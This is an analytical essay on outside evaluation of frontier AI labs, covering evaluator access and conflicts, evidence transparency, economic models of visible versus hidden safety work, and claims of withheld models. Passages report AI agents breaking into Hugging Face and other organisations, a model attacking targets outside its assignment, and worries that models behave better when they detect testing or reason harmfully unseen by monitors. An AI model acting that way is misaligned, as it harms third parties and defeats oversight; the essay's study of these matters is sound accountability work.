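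One of the claims Apollo will assess is that no model has tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. OpenAI will show Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but Apollo would have to search separately for any attempt the monitors missed.

| Arrangement | Access, including to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Internal data for 11 weeks; about 15 interviews on agreed topics | Own conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
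| Anthropic, first tier | A narrow investigation | Only with approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to an employee's; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI pilot (METR and Redwood) | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary; evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
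| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data and records; discussions with researchers | Two reports; Apollo can explain redactions but needs attestation or independent proof to use what staff say |

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements don't meet Altman's pledge to match Anthropic, and he is right about access. OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the project needs. An employee who notices something odd in one training run can usually look at the next one, but METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single run, so METR would need new permission to continue an investigation into another model.

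It is less clear that OpenAI has broken a promise. Mowshowitz calls Altman's statement a pledge, but ETV Bharat reports only that Altman supported the idea of evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI also describes the agreements as a first phase, so a wider one could follow. But it presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's statement. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from the stronger promise, though he hopes he is wrong.

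Anthropic's third tier comes close to what Amodei described, but METR is the only evaluator in it, and the first tier lets the company block publication. A lab could truthfully advertise "embedded evaluators" because of one permissive contract, even if most of its evaluators worked under strict ones. Still, by late November Anthropic had given one outside group nearly employee-level access, which OpenAI had not done.

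### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Suppose a strict evaluator would find a certain problem nine times in ten and a lenient one three times in ten. A strategic lab that knows this will hire the lenient one, and readers who don't know how it chose will trust a clean report too much. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they audit.

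Accenture is the clearest case of a possible conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and demanding independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it. Faculty's staff may do excellent work, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the business relationship had softened a report.

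Nonprofits avoid some of this problem. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though labs give it access and free use of their models. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to NPR's reporting in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (WFAE, 2026). Evaluators who study unreleased models need labs to give them access.

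That pressure has affected at least one report. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by its findings and said that, apart from redacted non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But according to The Indian Express, they also admitted that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but other evaluators may feel the same pressure and keep quiet about it.

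Labs also control how much time an evaluator gets. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for disclosing their working conditions and conflicts of interest. It says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio says in its disclosure for OpenAI's Astra model that it agreed with OpenAI on five, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, says evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

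Disclosures like SecureBio's let readers give less weight to a rushed test, though they don't give the evaluator more time. If an evaluator says it found no serious danger in four days, the public learns something about the model and perhaps more about the terms of the evaluator's access.

### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a personal capacity in September that people were too quick to talk about verifying labs' claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the claims aren't yet precise enough to verify. To verify a statement, an evaluator needs to know what would make it false. Labs mostly make broad statements about safety, and no lab's public statements cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and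 a good score on an alignment test may show only that the model learned to pass the test.

She therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists. They would propose hypotheses about the danger, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. She calls this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying about the data, but they could judge for themselves what the data meant.

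Cotra expects publication to benefit other labs first. A lab that wants to copy a rival's monitoring system has to learn how it works mainly from published reports, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately. Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies and have less to gain from going faster. Finally, it would expose bad evaluators. If all evaluators had to show their evidence and methods, a lab would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

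The main reply is that an evaluator can be useful without publishing the evidence. Apollo Research argues that a third party can examine a lab's sensitive internal material and report only the conclusion, which makes the lab's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because labs can train models on the answers to published test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne therefore treat protecting both sides' information as one problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

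Apollo's reply works best for narrow questions with an agreed method. Suppose a lab claims that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities before giving staff general access to it. An evaluator can compare the test dates with the access dates and answer yes or no, and few readers would need to see the dates themselves.

METR's question at Anthropic was different. It had to decide whether an index measured real progress, how much weight to give staff interviews, and how to separate AI's contribution from everything else. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence, and another competent team might have reached a different figure. METR acknowledged that its report didn't achieve evidence transparency, according to Infobae. Readers who see only the conclusion on a question like this learn what some well-informed people believe, but get little help deciding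 whether to agree.

Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make full transparency impossible. For example, METR and Redwood published an appendix on their methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but not their code or the prompts they gave to AI models. She still thinks careful readers could interpret that report about as well as she could. The redacted acceleration report fell well short of that standard, but METR specified which important evidence it couldn't discuss, so other researchers at least know what to ask for.

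### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its one page of voluntary measures includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how to carry out the assessments, so a lab could sign a contract on the terms of either OpenAI's summer pilot or Anthropic's third tier and claim to have kept its promise.

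Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported that no such laws existed, overlooking an audit law in Illinois. California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

A legal duty to admit evaluators would stop a lab from avoiding scrutiny by keeping them out, and evaluators would have less reason to fear that a harsh report would end the practice. But a law that only required labs to hire an auditor would leave them free to choose a lenient one, limit access and black out evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a nonprofit body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's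 accreditation for poor work, and the government would approve its standards.

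## Does good visible conduct predict good hidden conduct?

Evaluators have so far examined a few parts of a few labs. For everything else, outsiders tend to assume that a lab with a good public record also behaves well in private. They risk observability bias, giving conditions too much weight because they are easy to check. A lab that publishes its system cards on time and supports regulation may get credit for good security, though no outsider has examined it.

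People who judge a lab's sincerity rely heavily on the assumption that good visible conduct predicts good hidden conduct, because most of their evidence about motives comes from public acts. People who judge only behaviour don't need it, as long as they claim nothing about what they haven't seen. Those who put the burden of proof on the lab reject the assumption and give no credit for security until the lab proves its security.

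### One culture or one budget

There is a good case that labs that take more care in public also tend to take more care in private. The same managers often decide both whether to publish an embarrassing test result and whether staff may use a new model before anyone has tested it. Public work can also directly improve hidden work, because a lab writing a detailed risk report has to find out how well its internal monitoring works and may discover faults.

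But good visible conduct and good hidden conduct may also compete for the same people, money and attention. An engineer who is preparing a system card has less time to read the monitoring logs. If journalists and regulators praise only the system card, a short-staffed manager will be tempted to neglect the logs.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of competition in a 1991 paper on employees with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can do better by paying a fixed wage than by rewarding only the measurable task. Their argument assumes that employees will do some work without a bonus, as most people do.

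### A lab with two tasks

For a safety-motivated lab, the public is a little like the employer. Suppose the lab does v units of visible safety work and h units of hidden safety work. Each visible unit earns it a public reward r, in reputation, recruits and goodwill. Each hidden unit is worth s to the lab itself, perhaps because its leaders care about safety. The cost of effort rises with the total, so the lab's payoff is:

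rv + sh − (v + h)² ÷ 2

The effort of an extra unit of work, visible or hidden, reduces the lab's payoff by v + h. The lab therefore does only the kind of work with the higher return per unit, and stops when its total work equals that return. With s = 3 and r = 2, it does 3 units of hidden work and no visible work, for a payoff of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Outsiders would see none of this work and might call the lab careless.

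Now suppose the public cares more about safety and raises r to 4. The lab does 4 units of visible work and stops doing hidden work, for a payoff of 16 − 8 = 8. Its public record is now excellent. Its leaders still value hidden work as much as before, since s is still 3.

This extreme result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, meaning that an hour of one always makes the other more expensive by exactly as much as an hour of itself would. To relax it, replace the cost with (v² + h² + 2kvh) ÷ 2, where k measures how far one kind of work gets in the way of the other. When k is below 1 and the lab does some of each, it chooses:

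v = (r − ks) ÷ (1 − k²) and h = (s − kr) ÷ (1 − k²)

| Relation between the two kinds of work | k | Visible / hidden work when r = 2 | Visible / hidden work when r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 |
| Partial substitutes | 0.5 | 0.7 / 2.7 | 3.3 / 1.3 |
| Independent | 0 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 4.7 / 5.3 | 7.3 / 6.7 |

If visible and hidden work are partial substitutes, public pressure halves the hidden work. If they are independent, hidden work stays the same. If each makes the other easier, as when writing a risk report exposes a fault in the monitoring, public pressure increases both.

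The right value of k probably differs between tasks. A lab that publishes a safety framework may be more likely to follow it, because a lab can't easily follow rules it hasn't written down. Polishing a launch-day report and guarding model weights have much less in common, though both use the safety budget.

A comparison between labs could easily mislead outsiders about k. In the table's partial-substitutes case with r = 4, the lab does 3.3 units of visible work and 1.3 of hidden work. A second lab with three times the capacity, which needs a third as much effort for any given amount of work, would do 10 and 4. The lab with the better public record also does more hidden work, but if the public raised r again, hidden work would fall at both. So even if visible conduct predicts hidden conduct well today, pressing labs to improve their visible conduct may not improve the rest.

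Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests some remedies. A lab could give the two kinds of work to separate teams, so that no engineer has to choose between them, although the teams would still compete for money. Outsiders could also try to reward hidden work, but someone would have to measure it. If evaluators' reports made each unit of hidden work worth 4 to the lab instead of 3, with k = 0.5 and r = 4, the lab's hidden work would double from 1.3 to 2.7.

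### How much a good record should count for

Suppose we could score every lab on visible and hidden conduct, and the correlation between the scores was 0.3. Linear prediction would then put a lab that is two standard deviations above average in visible conduct only 0.6 standard deviations above average in hidden conduct. An observer with observability bias acts as if the correlation were 1, and so expects the lab to be two standard deviations above average in both.

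Nobody knows the correlation between visible and hidden conduct, and there are too few frontier labs to estimate it well. If researchers measured hidden conduct at eight labs and found a correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

American nursing homes offer a larger sample. In 2002 the federal government began publishing some measures of their quality nationwide but not others. The economist Susan Feng Lu found that the published measures improved while unpublished ones got worse, as the multitask model predicts. Rachel Werner and colleagues, who studied patients recovering after a hospital stay, found that unpublished measures improved overall. But they improved most at homes that scored well on the published measures, and stayed the same or got worse at homes that scored badly. The federal government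 already held the unpublished data on nursing homes, whereas much of the equivalent data on AI labs never leaves the company. Still, the studies give reason not to assume that either hypothesis holds for every organisation.

### Scorecards and missing evidence

Anyone who scores companies on safety has to decide how to treat a practice that a company has published nothing about. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, gathered evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

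Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.67 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI also got a C+ (2.31), and Google DeepMind got a C (2.08). The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) scored between 0.98 and 1.17, which is roughly a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people.

A company that discloses little can lose marks twice in this design, because it scores badly on information sharing and gives the experts less evidence to credit in the other domains. The survey partly fixes this, but companies report their own answers. A gap of 1.5 points between two companies could therefore reflect a large difference in practices, or a smaller difference in practices combined with a large difference in openness.

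The 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric for each of eight commitments. The companies had agreed to these commitments, beginning in 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

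The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, because 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%. If the researchers had left out the companies with no public evidence instead of giving them zero, the average would have tripled without any change in how well the companies protected their weights.

Both ways of treating silence can mislead. Suppose a scorecard lists ten practices. Lab A follows eight but publishes evidence for only four. Lab B follows five and reports all five successes and all five failures.

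| Treatment of silence | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as zero | 40% | 50% |
| Silent items left out | 100% | 50% |
| Lowest and highest possible scores | 40% to 100% | 50% |
| True score | 80% | 50% |

Counting unreported items as zero puts the labs in the wrong order. Leaving them out gets the order right here, but it gives Lab A a perfect score and would reward any lab for hiding its failures. Reporting the range is the most honest option because it shows both that outsiders can't tell which lab is better and how much they would learn if Lab A published more.

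Scoring silence as zero makes more sense as an incentive, because it gives a company a reason to disclose. It also fits the burden-of-proof position. But the resulting score doesn't measure how safe a company is.

OpenAI scored 83%, but by the following summer its agents had broken into Hugging Face, despite the staff warnings about monitoring that the House Democrats' letter describes. None of the eight commitments was about monitoring a lab's own agents, so the study wasn't wrong, but someone who took the score as a general sign of care would not have expected the break-in.

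### Public claims and inside evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports allow a more direct test, because METR has seen non-public versions of the reports or other internal evidence. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The reviews mostly check whether Anthropic's public claims are honest and well supported, rather than how much hidden safety work it does.

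The first comparison was favourable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in harmful ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the full report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic completed a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's assessment, though METR couldn't publish the answers.

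METR compared the full report with the public one and judged the redactions fairly small, properly marked and justified on balance. The redacted details included how Anthropic filtered training data and how its models differed. METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly in thinking that Opus 4 could be reasoning towards harmful ends without writing this down where the tests would catch it, though it considered this unlikely.

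The review also improved the report. METR listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of its review, and three and nine in the final version. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original complaints than the totals suggest. The published report therefore contained a better argument than Anthropic's first version, which is good for safety but makes the report a worse guide to what the company does without a reviewer.

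In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. METR worried that the model might have behaved better because it could detect that it was being tested. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

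The May review of Anthropic's February report on automated research was harsher, as the previous section described. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

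| Review | Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | Main problem METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Some overconfident reasoning about hidden motives |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions | Yes | Several weak supporting claims |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Yes, because of other evidence | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
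| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research; speed-up still below twofold | Yes on the risk; doubtful on the speed-up | The public version understated the acceleration |

Anthropic's main conclusions about risk have held up every time. Its supporting arguments have held up less well, and outsiders would need those arguments to judge the next, more capable model for themselves. The reviews cover different subjects, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's reports got steadily worse.

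### The twofold speed-up

The August 2026 risk report is the best case for comparing what a lab told the public with what it wrote in private. Anthropic had set a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. So it matters a good deal whether the speed-up is slightly less or slightly more than twofold.

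In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga relayed that message to investors the same day in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

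The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't an outright falsehood, but it left out how close the guess was to the line and how unsure the company was. As an illustration, suppose the line is 2, the estimate is 1.9, and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then about 37%. A reader who sees only "not yet" would probably guess a much smaller chance and have less reason to ask whether the promised precautions were ready.

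METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's estimate of about twofold acceleration, from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), can't settle the matter, because it describes progress three months later and measures the company's pace of improvement from all causes.

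Anthropic may have changed the wording for innocent reasons, such as shortening a complicated passage and removing figures that would help competitors. But "we may already have passed it" would have revealed no technique, so protecting secrets better explains why the figures were left out than why the doubt was. Leaving out the doubt also made the company look further from a threshold that carried obligations. One sentence isn't enough to show intent, but it does show that a reader of the public report would have been more reassured than its writers were.

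Other parts of the same episode count in Anthropic's favour. It gave METR the private version and didn't use its redaction rights to stop METR from revealing that the public version understated the acceleration. The report also contained unwelcome news. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are automatic filters for dangerous requests. The gap led it to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

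Anthropic's disclosure of that gap is good evidence of honesty, but for most of a year the company didn't know about the weakness, so its published assurances didn't reflect it and even a sincere spokesperson couldn't have told outsiders about it. Visible care and good intentions therefore predict good hidden conduct only if the lab is also competent enough to know what is happening inside it.

### Labs that invite reviewers

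Labs choose whether to let reviewers in, and this can make public conduct seem to predict hidden conduct better than it does. Suppose there are 20 labs, ten with good public records and ten with poor ones, and half of each group behave well in private, so that public conduct predicts nothing. If labs admit reviewers only when they have a good public record to protect and expect to pass, five labs will admit them and all five will pass. Someone who looked at the results could easily conclude that a good public record guarantees good hidden conduct, even though only half of the labs with good records behave well in private.

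Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents used inside the companies. Meta had ranked near the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's index a few months earlier, so a strong public record isn't a condition for taking part. But participation was voluntary, and a lab that expected a disastrous result could have declined.

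A lab also chooses what outside reviewers examine and on what terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a lab can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than all those it commissioned. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report itself but hadn't done so when the report came out, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

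The four reviews in the table all concern one company, so they can't show whether labs with better public records behave better in private. To find out, evaluators would have to ask the same questions at every frontier lab, including those with poor public records, and publish the results whether or not the labs liked them. They could also test whether visible work crowds out hidden work. California's SB 53 made safety frameworks and transparency reports compulsory in January 2026, which gave labs a strong new reason to do visible work. If staff records show that hours spent on internal monitoring and security fell soon afterwards at several labs, visible work probably does crowd out hidden work.

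## Can a lab prove that it is holding a model back?

When a lab keeps a finished model off the market because it is dangerous, it gives up sales for safety. Outsiders could learn a lot about the lab from that if they could be sure it had happened. But they can't tell from its releases whether the lab has withheld a powerful model or only claims to have, because no model is released in either case.

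"We are holding a model back" usually contains five claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would verify it |
|---|---|
| The model exists | A record from the time that the lab can't have altered since, or an outsider who has used the model |
| It is as capable as the lab says | An outsider's tests of that model |
| Nobody is using it | Logs of who ran it, checked against the lab's use of computing power |
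| Safety is the reason | Internal documents from before the decision, and evidence that the lab could otherwise have sold the model |
| The lab isn't building anything stronger | A complete list of training runs, checked against all the lab's chips |

A lab that pauses training makes similar claims. It says that it stopped a particular run, that safety was the reason and, sometimes, that it didn't move the chips to another run.

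### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Outsiders could eventually check the first two claims. OpenAI had published sample texts and let a few journalists try the model. In August two researchers from Brown University released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. From November anyone could download OpenAI's model and test it.

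The reason for the delay is harder to establish. Scarce computing power can't explain it, because the model was already finished and releasing a file takes very little computing. But some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and the announcement brought it many headlines. OpenAI also had no product to sell, so it lost little revenue by waiting. It continued its research despite delaying the release, and in May 2020 it published a paper on GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

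### The first Claude

Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and put safety research ahead of a public launch. It released Claude in March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, which Anthropic published in April 2022, is some evidence that the company had a similar model that year. The paper describes chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. It shows that Anthropic could build a working chatbot by then, but not that this chatbot was the model Anthropic later called Claude, or that it was ready for customers.

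There are also ordinary business reasons to wait. In early 2022 nobody knew how many people would want a general-purpose assistant built on a large language model. Anthropic was small and would have needed many more chips and staff to serve the public. It spent some months testing Claude with a few partner companies before the launch, as a company would with any unfinished product. CSET credited Anthropic with giving up revenue, but outsiders haven't seen the plans that would show how much Anthropic expected to lose. A 2022 budget with a launch date, a price and chips set aside for customers would be good evidence that Anthropic could have launched and chose not to.

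The timing of the release fits both explanations. Anthropic's stated concern was that releasing Claude would push the frontier, and it would do so less once ChatGPT was out. By then Anthropic also knew how popular such an assistant could be.

METR's November 2026 report may contain new evidence. According to The Indian Express, it lists a model called "Unreleased 2022", which could be the withheld Claude, though the newspaper doesn't identify it as such. Anthropic gave METR that name for the assessment and uses a different one internally. It also trained more than one model in 2022, and "unreleased" is an odd description of a model that went on sale the next year, unless it refers to an early version that never went on sale. If Anthropic or METR confirmed the match, the model's benchmark scores would be useful evidence of how good the withheld Claude was, but not of why Anthropic withheld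 it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic, Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with minimal human help. Anthropic gave access only to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, and gave them $100 million in credits.

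The partners could confirm that the model existed, and METR provided some outside evidence of its ability. In May, METR added an early version to its public chart and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

Anthropic's own figures for Mythos are incomplete. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* has a table of 19 results, eight of which have no score for another company's model. Those eight include both cybersecurity tests, which matter most here because Anthropic withheld the model over its hacking ability. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with existing tools for finding software flaws or said how often it raised false alarms. If 900 of every 1,000 flaws a model reports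 are false alarms, the model is much less useful to a hacker than the total suggests.

The main rival explanation is a shortage of chips, which R&D World says probably also influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, and the head of Claude Code said the company had to manage capacity. Claude's website had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% availability). Outages can have other causes, but a company that is short of chips has good reason to offer its most compute-intensive model to a few large customers first.

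Both reasons could be true. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how many customers Anthropic could have served in April, and it would also help to know what changed before the company widened access. Safety is the more likely reason if Anthropic had plenty of chips but waited for better safeguards, and probably wasn't the reason if it had the safeguards but waited for chips.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses the claim that the model was as useful to them as working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely, but estimates that such a gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Even a much smaller gain would matter to someone who wants labs to slow down. Restricting the release may have protected the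 public from hackers, but Anthropic could still use Mythos to help build its next model.

### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

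In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) This wording is ambiguous, though news outlets reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. "With tool-use" could describe all three activities or only inference. If it describes all three, OpenAI could have continued any training that didn't involve tools. OpenAI also didn't name the models. An evaluator can't confirm a pause without knowing which runs should have stopped, and when.

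For the most part, outsiders have only the companies' word that these pauses took place. METR and Redwood had researchers at OpenAI until 11 August, but their job was to examine its monitoring system. METR was also at Anthropic during August and September, and learned that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. Anthropic therefore had not stopped all training, which is consistent with its announcement that it had paused only some training environments.

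The need to fix a fault is another good explanation for all these pauses. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers will probably stop similar work while it looks for the fault, whatever it thinks about the long-term dangers of AI, and its lawyers would probably insist on this. Most strategic labs would pause too, so a pause of this kind is weak evidence about motives. Publicity is a less convincing explanation, because the announcements drew attention to embarrassing failures.

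Outsiders also can't tell whether the hold on OpenAI's largest run delayed GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold. OpenAI said it would end the September pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. METR has since agreed to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR is allowed to see and publish the dates when that run stopped and restarted, it could supply some of the missing evidence.

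### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' summary of the report.

Tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, support OpenAI's account but can't show how GPT-6.1 behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, according to The Next Web. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

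OpenAI may instead have shelved the model because the product wasn't finished. A business doesn't want an agent that alters files it was told to leave alone, so a lab that cared only about sales might have shelved the model too. To learn about OpenAI's motives, outsiders would need a case where customers wanted a model as it was and OpenAI still refused to sell it. Outsiders also can't tell from the shelved public release whether OpenAI's staff use the model.

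### Why silence is hard to read

All these cases became public. Labs may also have unreleased models that they have never mentioned, and outsiders have to decide what to infer from the silence.

The earlier example of three labs with security grades was a small version of an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose every lab has a score between 0 and 1 for how carefully it handles unreleased models, with all scores equally common. Each lab can prove its score at no cost, and outsiders value a lab at whatever they believe its score to be. If all labs below some threshold t stay silent, outsiders will value each silent lab at the average, t ÷ 2. But a lab just below t would be valued at almost t if it disclosed its score, so it discloses. The same is true at every threshold above zero, so the best of the silent labs keep disclosing until only the worst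 lab has nothing to gain by it.

The argument fails if disclosure is costly. Let the cost be c. A lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so:

t − c = t ÷ 2, which gives t = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.2, every lab scoring below 0.4 stays silent, and outsiders value each silent lab at 0.2. A lab scoring 0.5 would keep 0.3 after the cost, which is more than 0.2, so it discloses. A lab scoring 0.35 would keep only 0.15, so it stays silent.

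| Cost of disclosure | Labs that stay silent | What outsiders think a silent lab is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a lab with a score of 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Those below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | Those below 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | All | 0.5 |

Outsiders are right about the silent labs on average but can be badly wrong about any one of them. For example, when the cost is 0.2, outsiders treat a silent lab with a score of 0.39 the same as one with a score of 0.01.

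Disclosure can be harmful, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's report on its research. Even announcing only that a model exists can help rivals, because they learn that a certain result is possible.

Labs that have proof can also stay silent when disclosure is free, if other labs have no proof to offer. Suppose a quarter of labs kept no usable logs, and outsiders don't know which. Those labs have an average score of 0.5, which raises the score outsiders expect from any silent lab. Labs that could prove a score below one third then do better by staying silent.

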